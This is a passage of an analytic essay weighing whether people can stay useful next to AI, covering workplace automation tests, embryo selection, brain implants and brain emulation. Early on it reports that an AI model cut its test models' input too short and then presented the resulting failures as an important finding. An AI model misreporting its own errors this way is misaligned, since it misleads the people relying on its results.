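The best evidence that people still add value comes from work with no answer key. Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the first round, six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task, without human help.

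In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that these may have been the easy criteria, so the score does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague who glanced at the setup could have prevented this mistake.

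Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. An AI that can't recognise a better human answer is a poor choice for selecting a team's answers.

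Epoch tested AI alone against a human standard, so it did not measure a team either. But its staff would have had to correct the output before using it, and by that standard the corrected version would be better. A person with AI therefore does better than AI alone on these tasks (T − A is above zero), though correcting the output might take so long that the employee would do better to start from scratch. The human contribution can also end suddenly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, the best average score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.

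Google DeepMind has published a figure from a much larger workplace. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code in October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. "Steer" could mean anything from designing the whole change to typing three words, as Sumner did, so the figure doesn't show how much people added. To find out, Google would have to let the AI finish a random sample of those changes alone and compare the results.

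People seem to add most to research at the beginning, when deciding what is worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading scholar has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

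This advantage may be temporary too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks, with a separate coding agent running the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. The two sets of findings are compatible, because choosing the next experiment on a given problem is a narrower skill than choosing the problem. Still, the human part of the work has shifted from writing code to designing studies to choosing questions, and few earlier stages of research remain for people to move to.

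### Goals and preferences

People can still contribute by deciding what the work is for. Of the jobs Licklider gave to humans in 1960, setting goals looks the most durable, because it does not require being better than the machine at anything. A chef might have to choose between two cancer treatments, one of which would probably give her six more months of life but destroy her sense of taste. An AI may estimate both effects better than any doctor, but whether the exchange is worth it depends on how much she values each, and she needs no medical skill to judge that.

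Philosophers have proposed AI advisers that work on this principle. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes one, from Giubilini and Savulescu, that works out what the user's stated values imply for a decision. Lara and Deckers prefer an adviser that asks probing questions, like Socrates, and leaves the user to reach a conclusion. This second design would do more to preserve the user's ability to notice when the adviser is wrong, because it keeps the user reasoning, while the first needs only a statement of values.

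But preferences are also facts about a person, and AI can learn them. A personal agent that has read ten years of the chef's messages might predict her choice more accurately than she could on the day of the diagnosis. If she contributed only information, her contribution could disappear as the chess player's judgement did. But she also has the authority to decide. Her refusal is final even if the AI was sure she would accept, just as an election still counts when pollsters have correctly predicted the result. No improvement in AI can remove that authority, though people could give it up.

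This kind of authority doesn't make a person as capable as the AI, just as deciding how many bedrooms a house has doesn't make a client as capable as the architect. The authority is also worth less if the person can't tell whether they got what they asked for, which is easy to check with a dinner but very hard with a pension policy whose effects appear over forty years. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an adviser to nudge users towards the company's interests, and someone who relied on that adviser to explain the options might never notice.

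AI advice might even make people's goals more alike, as it did their answers in Fügener and colleagues' experiment. This is speculation, because the experiment used images with correct labels rather than questions about how to live, which have no correct answer. The possibility is worth testing before millions of people ask the same few systems what goals they should have.

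## What can be gained by enhancing living brains

As AI improves, people add less by working with it, and they would have to become more capable to keep up. Parents can already pay to have embryos tested for predicted intelligence. A short formula gives the likely gain, but this cannot enhance people who are already born. Brain-computer interfaces could in principle enhance adults, though so far they have mostly restored abilities lost to injury or disease.

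### Choosing among embryos

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body and transfers one or more of the resulting embryos to the womb. Each embryo has a different mixture of the parents' genes. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. This process doesn't alter any genes, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

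On average, the gain over picking an embryo at random is

expected gain = i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the siblings' predicted values. The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the best embryo is above the average one, and it depends only on the number of embryos.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014) applied this to IQ, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. They assumed a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper. For the best of ten embryos, i is 1.54, so the gain is about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5).

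That spread assumed a much better predictor than anyone had in 2014. For a real predictor,

s = R × f × 15/√2

R is the correlation between the score and measured IQ among unrelated people. The √2 is there because siblings have about half the genetic variance of strangers. The factor f allows for the effect of upbringing. Among strangers, a score partly reflects upbringing because parents who pass on certain genes also tend to provide certain homes. Embryos from one couple would grow up in the same home, so that part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* notes that these family effects are strongest for cognitive and educational traits.

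Estimates of the gain from embryo selection have varied with how much of the variance in IQ the genetic predictor is assumed to explain. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that common genetic variants explain a third of the variance. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used a lower figure of 14%, from a study of siblings, and got a limit of about 6 points. The best polygenic score then available explained 4.9%, which gives 3.6 points by the same method.

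Predictors have since improved. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in a British test of reasoning, so R is about 0.405. Its predictions were 88% as strong within families, so f is 0.88 and s is about 3.8 points.

| Embryos | Selection intensity (i) | Gain with the 2014 assumption (s = 7.5) | Gain with the new predictor (s = 3.8) |
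|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.3 |

So choosing the best of ten embryos would now gain about 6 points, half the 2014 figure. The true gain in ability may be nearer 7, because the test was short and therefore noisy. But ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number for one couple, and some transferred embryos never become babies. The score is also only about two-thirds as strong a predictor among African Americans, which would cut their gain to just under 4 points. The score underlies a commercial product and its weights are secret, so outsiders can't fully check how it works.

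A gain of six IQ points is smaller than it sounds for one child. *Science fictions* points out that people who retake an IQ test after a month typically score 8 points higher or lower than they did the first time. The gain would matter more across a population, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the number of people at the top. If every child gained 5.8 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 220. A country with three times as many exceptional scientists might well make faster progress. But their abilities would still fall within the existing human range, and AI has surpassed the best human mathematicians.

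The gain is also slow to arrive. A child conceived by IVF this month would not reach 25, about the age when researchers begin to make their own contributions, until 2052. By comparison, less than four years passed between the release of GPT-4 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Parents who select for intelligence are less able to select for other traits, since the embryo with the highest predicted IQ is usually not the one with the best predicted health. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies, tried one firm's longevity index on a set of twenty embryos and found that the healthiest would gain 1.66 years of healthy life. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, thinks many parents will be disappointed, because a child's environment and own choices matter too. Ishii wants governments to consider banning the practice, perhaps with later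 exceptions for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

### Stronger genetic methods

Selecting once among a couple's embryos can only find the best child they might have had anyway. Iterated embryo selection would repeat the selection over several generations in a laboratory. Technicians would choose the highest-scoring embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Each round might take six months or less. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, Carl Shulman first described it in its present form in 2009.

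If every round added as much as the first, five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 29 points with the new predictor, or 58 with the spread assumed in 2014. This would take two and a half years instead of five human generations. Gains would probably shrink each round, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on. The polygenic scores would probably also become less accurate, because they rely heavily on markers near the variants that affect the trait, and each reshuffling of the genes separates some markers from those variants.

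The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have done it in mice, but nobody can yet do it reliably and safely with human cells. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought that eggs and sperm from stem cells could make "very large changes" possible. A social drawback is that the children would be less closely related to the couples who raised them, because a programme would need many donors to avoid inbreeding.

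Gene editing would change the variants directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination. Intelligence depends on so many variants that an editor would have to make many accurate changes in one embryo. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells embryo testing and so has a commercial interest in the alternative to editing, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that this "may be quite a few years away".

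Raising large numbers of people to the level of the most gifted who have ever lived would be extraordinary, and it is a more reasonable expectation than IQs of 300 or more. Some enthusiasts get the 300 figure by adding up the effects of all the known genetic variants. It has no clear meaning, because IQ describes where someone ranks among other people, and a score of 200 already corresponds to about one person in 77 billion. No study has measured what genes do at that level, because there are no such people to study.

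### Too late for AI, or too early

If the missing techniques take 15 to 30 years to develop and deploy, and the children take another 20 to grow up, the first greatly enhanced researchers would start work between about 2060 and 2075. If AI surpasses people in every field within the next 15 years, these researchers will arrive far too late to keep up. If AI stalls for half a century, they could transform science, but the gap they were supposed to close would be much smaller. Genetic enhancement would therefore determine whether humans keep up with AI only if AI's progress falls between these two cases.

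Supporters can reply that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and that even a small chance of having enhanced people ready in time is worth a lot. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone builds an AI capable of destroying humanity, and that enhanced people would know how to prevent the disaster. Having them ready in year 40 rather than year 50 would save humanity in about 5% of cases (0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰). If the yearly chance were 10%, the figure would be about 1%, which would still plainly justify the spending.

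The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on assuming that enhanced people would find the solution and that others would act on it. The argument is also about safety, and doesn't require enhanced people to match AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book urging a halt to advanced AI, take a similar position in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They answer no, but favour enhancement because smarter humans might help find a way out of the danger. The case for genetic methods is much weaker without a halt, because the enhanced humans would need time to grow up.

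### Whether ordinary people could trust enhanced ones

If the stronger methods worked, ordinary people could come to depend on enhanced people instead of on AI. Society would then face a version of the alignment problem that AI researchers study, because it would need some assurance that its most capable members wanted what was good for everyone else.

Alignment could be harder to solve for enhanced people than for AI. Developers can copy an AI system, pause it, restore an earlier version, test it in thousands of invented situations and partly inspect its internal workings. Nobody can do most of these things to a person, and trying would be deeply wrong. Humans are also known to scheme, seize power and behave worse once they have it. Parents might try to select for kindness as well as intelligence, but each experiment would take about 20 years, and existing data would be of little help in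 predicting how the two traits combine in minds unlike any that have existed. Enhanced people would also differ from one another, so success with one would not guarantee success with the next.

This is a good answer to the assumption that enhanced humans would be safe simply because they are human. But the circumstances that restrain people and not machines deserve more weight. Enhanced people could not copy themselves overnight, and society would have two decades' notice while they grew up. They would expect to grow old, like the young people who leave retirees' property alone, and most of the first generation, at least, would have unenhanced parents whom they loved.

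A gain of six points would not create a new kind of ruler. That problem becomes serious only if enhancement is strong enough to give people a chance of keeping up with AI.

### Drugs, nutrition and training

Enhancing adults would avoid the 20-year wait, but no known drug makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. A stimulant that helps someone concentrate until the evening is closer to a tool than an enhancement, because the benefit ends when the drug wears off. *SRG 4*, the notes of a 2014 reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that Bostrom thought such drugs probably held little promise. The most optimistic figure in the notes is a guess by Gwern, who would not have been surprised if creatine, a common food supplement, added 3 IQ points.

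Correcting a deficiency works better. In the discussion below the notes, one participant put the average gain from treating iodine deficiency at 3 to 4 points, and another estimated that falling exposure to lead had added perhaps 5 points among American teenagers between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. These gains are excellent reasons to improve diets and replace lead pipes, but such measures bring people up to what they would have been in a healthier environment. Someone who already has enough iodine gains nothing from more.

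Training can greatly improve a particular skill, such as playing an instrument, but practicing one mental task usually does little for unrelated ones. Training can also keep people from losing abilities through disuse, so it is a better remedy for dependence on AI than for the capability gap.

Researchers could in theory find a stronger treatment for adults, but they would start with much less information than geneticists, who can compare the DNA and test scores of hundreds of thousands of people. Each trial might take months or years, and an adult brain has lost much of the flexibility that lets a child's brain adjust to a change.

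### Reading signals from the brain

A brain-computer interface can read brain activity to infer what a person intends, or write to the brain to make the person sense, feel or know something. Reading is much further advanced than writing.

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a small disc of skull and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the area that controls movement. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, software translates the signals and moves it. Before the implant, Arbaugh had to tap a screen with a stick held in the mouth.

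Neuralink has reported that Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second at a cursor task, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Other teams have decoded speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A computer decoded her brain activity as she tried to speak, producing 62 words a minute, but with a large vocabulary it got about a quarter of them wrong. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) reports 97.5% accuracy for a man with ALS, who conversed at about 32 words a minute.

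| Channel | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Speech implant (Card and colleagues) | 32 |
| Ordinary typing | about 50 |
| Speech implant (Willett and colleagues) | 62 |
| Conversation | about 160 |
| Silent reading | about 240 |

These implants restore lost function rather than enhance healthy brains. Producing 32 accurate words a minute is life-changing for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person who had the same brain surgery would talk through the implant at a fifth of the usual speed.

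Engineers will probably make the implants faster, but the person's own speed may soon become the limit. Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. A typist at 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second, and each character carries roughly one bit because English is so predictable. Other fast tasks give similar rates. If people choose what to do or say at that pace, a connection a thousand times faster would be idle most of the time.

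### Writing to the brain

Writing signals into the nervous system already works for some senses. A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve, which lets many deaf people follow speech. Doctors also stimulate areas deep in the brain to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In both cases, the device supplies a signal or changes a pattern of activity, and the brain does the remaining processing.

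Learning French changes connections across large parts of the brain, and those changes depend on what the person already knew. To load French directly, a device would have to make changes suited to that person's brain without damaging the memories and skills that use the same cells.

Bostrom made this objection in *Superintelligence*. As *SRG 4* summarises it, each brain represents concepts in its own way, so there is no standard format for copying them from one brain to another. Bostrom also thought that the health risks were substantial, that eyes and hands were hard to improve on as channels for information, and that other constraints in the brain would limit people even if the channels improved.

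Yudkowsky and Soares write that screens already pump information from the internet into the brain. An implant that only delivered the same words would save little effort, because most of the effort goes into understanding them. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are still far from understanding the brain's "data format" well enough to do that.

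A rough calculation suggests that faster output alone would help a programmer only a little. Suppose a programmer spends a tenth of the working day typing and the rest reading, thinking and talking. An interface that made typing instantaneous would let the programmer finish the same work in 90% of the time, which is about an 11% increase in speed. To double the programmer's speed, the interface would have to speed up the thinking too.

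### Musk, Kurzweil and the case for merging

Musk's answer is that people would experience a closely enough connected AI as part of themselves. In a 2017 interview with the writer Tim Urban, he compared AI to a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, and the cortex, which does most deliberate thinking. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", and he expected that someone whose AI had solved a problem would likewise feel that they had solved it themselves.

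Perhaps they would, but a feeling of ownership doesn't show who did the work. If the AI layer can solve the problem without the cortex and the cortex can't solve it without the AI, then T − A is zero however it feels. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav looked for a clear account of how merging would work and found none. Most proposals amounted to faster interaction, which multiplies a person's abilities by a fixed factor. If an interface made people twice as good at supervising AI, the benefit would be gone once AI became twice as capable. niplav adds that an interface able to write to the brain could let a hostile AI manipulate its user more directly than words or pictures can.

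The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with machines. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports his view that external devices, such as phones, slow down people's access to the power of AI. They do slow it a little, but many of today's AI agents work for hours on a single instruction, so saving a few seconds at the start of such a task makes almost no difference.

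A better reply is that devices could read more than deliberate messages. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines looking over an AI agent's work while wearing a headband. The headband picks up confusion at a badly labelled graph, annoyance at a clumsy paragraph and curiosity about an equation, and the agent revises its work in response, without a word from the user. People have many such reactions that they never type. The figure of 10 bits per second measures what people express, so it doesn't rule out collecting more from the brain.

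The band could make a person with AI considerably more effective, especially at deciding what the work is for. It would tell the AI more about its user but would not improve the user's own ability. Bashkansky expects that by 2030 going without the band will be annoying, like talking with a powerful alien who isn't sure what she wants. That describes growing reliance, and perhaps dependence. Only her picture of 2035 includes enhancement in the strict sense, because she hopes that by then devices that write to the brain will make her think faster even with the AI switched off. She does not explain how they would do it.

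### Where the companies stand

Neuralink is furthest along with trials. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a trial called LINK. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work, and that people with ALS may be eligible for the new trial. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) calls the trial "pivotal", meaning that it should produce the main evidence for a later decision on whether the company may sell the device. The FDA has not approved the implant, and Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end. Success would show that the implant helps people with paralysis, but would not be evidence that a healthy person should want one.

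Most of the newer companies hope to avoid surgery, which would make many more people willing to use an interface. Conduit, which Bashkansky joined in July, trains models to turn brain signals recorded outside the skull into text. She reports that each tenfold increase in the hours of data brings the same improvement in how closely the model's output matches the meaning of what people actually wrote. That is encouraging while data are scarce, but after 10,000 hours, the same improvement would take another 90,000. She compares the current models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could write fluent sentences but often drifted off topic.

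Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is also looking for alternatives to implanted electrodes, including ultrasound. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. This is a reason to build an interface, but the company has yet to show that an interface can achieve a merge.

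Several other groups are interested in ultrasound. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with it. Ultrasound is attractive because it can cover more of the brain than electrodes can. According to *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by Aleph, another company in the field, a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, which is enough to steer a cursor but not to follow thoughts spread across the whole organ. Aleph has used ultrasound to make a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain through the intact skull, but it has not yet read a thought that way. Active neurons draw in more blood, so blood flow shows which areas are working. The response takes seconds, however, so this method may be better at detecting what someone is thinking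 about than at following the thought word by word.

Subsense, which Kurzweil joined in September 2026 as an adviser on products and vision, has the most ambitious plan but the fewest results. Users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would control the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. Subsense intends to start with medical uses and sell to consumers later, so healthy adults could not expect to benefit for many years, if ever.

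To write knowledge into the brain, a company would first have to discover how the brain stores it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AI researchers might use that discovery to improve AI before anyone had turned it into a safe implant. A new training method can be in use within weeks, while a brain implant needs years of trials.

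## Whether emulated brains could compete with AI

The brain implants now in trials do not make the brain itself faster. A whole brain emulation would run on the same kind of computer as AI, which is why Chalmers thought people would probably have to give up their biological brains to match machines. Whether that would work depends on how soon anyone can build an emulation and how far AI has advanced by then.

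### From a brain to a running model

Technicians would first preserve the brain with chemicals that lock its structure in place. No known method can scan a living brain in enough detail, so the person would have to be dead already or die in the process. The technicians would then cut the brain into tens of millions of slices, each about 30 nanometres thick, and photograph them with electron microscopes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a gel to swell the tissue to 16 to 24 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can pick out the details.

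Next, software traces each neuron (nerve cell) from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People correct the software's mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

A connectome does nothing until someone adds equations for the cells. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains a very simple version, which Shiu and colleagues used to model a fruit fly's brain in 2024. Each neuron has a voltage V, measured from its resting level, which rises with incoming signals and otherwise leaks away:

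τ dV/dt = −V + I

Here I is the input and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. Every neuron it connects to then receives a push of strength

w = c × n × s

where n is the number of synapses between the two, s is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits, and c is a constant for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and the same τ, and found c by trial and error.

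The last step is to run the model, ideally in a real or simulated body, and compare it with the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, whereas a simulation only has to get the behaviour right. Its example of a simulation is a chatbot trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the chatbot would probably make something up, while an emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

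### Worms, flies and a speck of human brain

By that standard, nobody has yet emulated any animal. The neuron counts below are from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | All of it, in several worms | Crawl in a simulated world |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Reproduce a few visual responses |
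| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | All of it | Predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly corrected | Imitate pieces of the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, barely corrected | Run simplified networks of human size, without a real person's wiring |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. But the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain.

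The boldest claims concern the fruit fly. In March 2026, after the startup Eon Systems had released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon had connected Shiu and colleagues' model to an existing virtual body. Events such as touching sugar activated sensory neurons in the model, and every 15 milliseconds software read a few hand-picked neurons and directed the body to turn, walk, groom or feed. The body's own controllers, which other researchers had already trained to move like a fly, then produced the movements. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

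Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more careful than the company's announcement. It acknowledges that the model largely lacks learning and hormonal changes, and that the team chose some links between brain and body by hand.

A real fly works out its leg movements in the ventral nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model left out. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a wiring map of a male fly that includes the cord, with over 166,000 neurons in all. Hobbyists soon used the map to build simulated flies that "played" video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensing to moving. The simulated fly in Beat Saber, for example, had been trained so heavily on one song that it made little use of what it saw.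 A month later, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) attempted the harder task of producing behaviour from the wiring without training it.

Barnett wrote in June 2023 that "we still haven't simulated the simplest of organisms". Whether that is still true depends on what counts as simulating. BAAIWorm, a model described by Peking University, has 96 muscles and moves through a three-dimensional environment, so scientists have now simulated some of what a worm does. But its synapses never change, so it cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) still called the worm an open problem. It quotes Dalrymple, a researcher who was working on the worm, as writing in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. If a simulation must learn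 and represent a particular worm, Barnett's remark still holds more than three years later.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Scientists have had the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm C. elegans since 1986. In the forty years since, no one has produced a working emulation of the worm, which is good evidence that wiring is not enough. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes or how easily the receiving cell fires. It also contains little about the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave when an animal is hungry or afraid.

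Recording a living brain could supply some of this, but the best recordings so far capture only about 80% of the brain at once in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in the worm. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* reports that the worm's wiring, activity and molecular data are hard to combine because they came from different worms. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute also wants the chemical signature of every connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

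The rules by which a brain changes are probably the hardest part to emulate. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay with rough estimates made with the help of Claude, argues that a model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. If the rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might at first sound like the original person and then drift, much as long-term use of a drug can alter mood and personality. Scientists can't watch synapses change throughout a living brain, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then take them apart. The essay puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements and $5 to $10 billion for 100 million, but nobody knows how many measurements scientists would need.

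### A hundred years of work in one

A working emulation could run faster than a human brain. At 100 times human speed, it would do a year's work in 3.65 days.

That is the most it could gain, because some work involves waiting for physical processes that a faster mind can't speed up. Suppose a biologist spends 60% of her time thinking and writing and 40% waiting for cells to grow. At 100 times the speed, her year's work would take 0.6/100 + 0.4, or about 0.41 years, so she would be only about 2.5 times as productive. A mathematician would gain nearly the full hundredfold. Emulations would therefore gain most in work done entirely on a computer, which is also where AI has advanced fastest.

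Current hardware couldn't reach 100 times human speed. A detailed model has to update every neuron about every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At 100 times human speed, that leaves one microsecond per update, roughly the time a message takes to travel between machines and back. The essay estimates a practical limit of about five times human speed. Even that is far beyond anything built so far. In 2024, a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran about 120 times slower than real time.

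The ability to copy emulated brains may matter more than their speed. Training a surgeon takes many years, but anyone with enough hardware could copy an emulated one. The essay estimates the data at 3 to 5 petabytes. At 100 gigabytes a second, four petabytes would take about 11 hours to transfer. But a thousand copies of one expert would be a poor substitute for a thousand different experts, because they would share the same blind spots and a vote among them would correct few mistakes.

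An emulation would not age with a body, and its owner could restore it from a backup after an accident. But it would still depend on a data centre for electricity and chips, and on someone willing to run it.

Researchers could also test a change on a copy of an emulation and undo it if it failed. That would make emulations far easier to improve than living brains, though the failed copies might be people who suffered. Emulations would also lack some of the limits that made genetically enhanced people seem less alarming, since they could multiply overnight and would not expect to grow old. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulation would start with more or less human values, but warns that it would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity.

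### McKenzie and Barnett

In Colbourn's thread, Andy McKenzie suggested that emulation could blur Barnett's division between humans and AI, and asked whether even upgraded emulations would be "totally unable to compete". Barnett replied that by the time anyone could simulate a human brain, AI would already be better at almost any mental task. He also saw good reasons in principle to expect software to be easier to improve than emulation technology. He thought people might try to merge with AI to keep up, but did not expect them to overtake ordinary software that way.

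McKenzie agreed that AI would very likely come first, but he was thinking about a later period, when people were starting to retire from all jobs. He argued that emulation would be possible by then and that many people would fear AI taking over, so they would work hard to make emulations competitive in some important ways, such as judgement, perhaps with help from regulation. He granted that the result might stretch the definition of a human.

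Barnett's claim about the order of events looks stronger now than it did then. AI has since outperformed generalist physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put human brain emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

His claim about improvement needs more defence, because an emulation is software too. But nobody designed the brain. AI developers can discard an architecture that performs badly and train another, while people who want to preserve a particular person have to keep most of what they scanned, including parts that do nothing for abstract thought. An emulation would also be very expensive. The essay estimates that one would need about 20,000 H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, and that these would cost $40,000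 an hour in total. An hour of its thinking would therefore cost $40,000 at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

Those figures could fall substantially. Some estimates of the computing needed to do the brain's work without copying its biology are about a thousand times lower. If the whole cost fell in proportion, an emulation would cost $40 an hour and undercut the professional. But cheaper chips would help AI just as much, and simplifying the emulation might remove what made it a particular person. So Barnett is probably right about general mental work, even if emulation turns out much cheaper than it looks today.

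McKenzie's prediction about frightened societies has less support so far. Eon describes its mission as building emulations "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", which is very close to the motive McKenzie had in mind. But Eon is a startup, not a national effort, and the guardrails Burnham proposed in November concern control over AI, not emulation. Fear might still increase funding for emulation later, when more people have lost their jobs.

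Regulation could create demand for emulations. A law might require a human mind, living or emulated, to approve every large loan or military order. That would give emulations work without making them as capable as the AI they supervised, but a living person could give the same approval with the same judgement at a small fraction of the price. An emulation would be worth paying for where decisions came too fast for living people, though at five times human speed it would still be too slow to keep up with many AI systems. A country that insisted on emulations would also have higher costs than one that didn't, so such a law would work best if other countries adopted it too.

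### If AI builds the emulations

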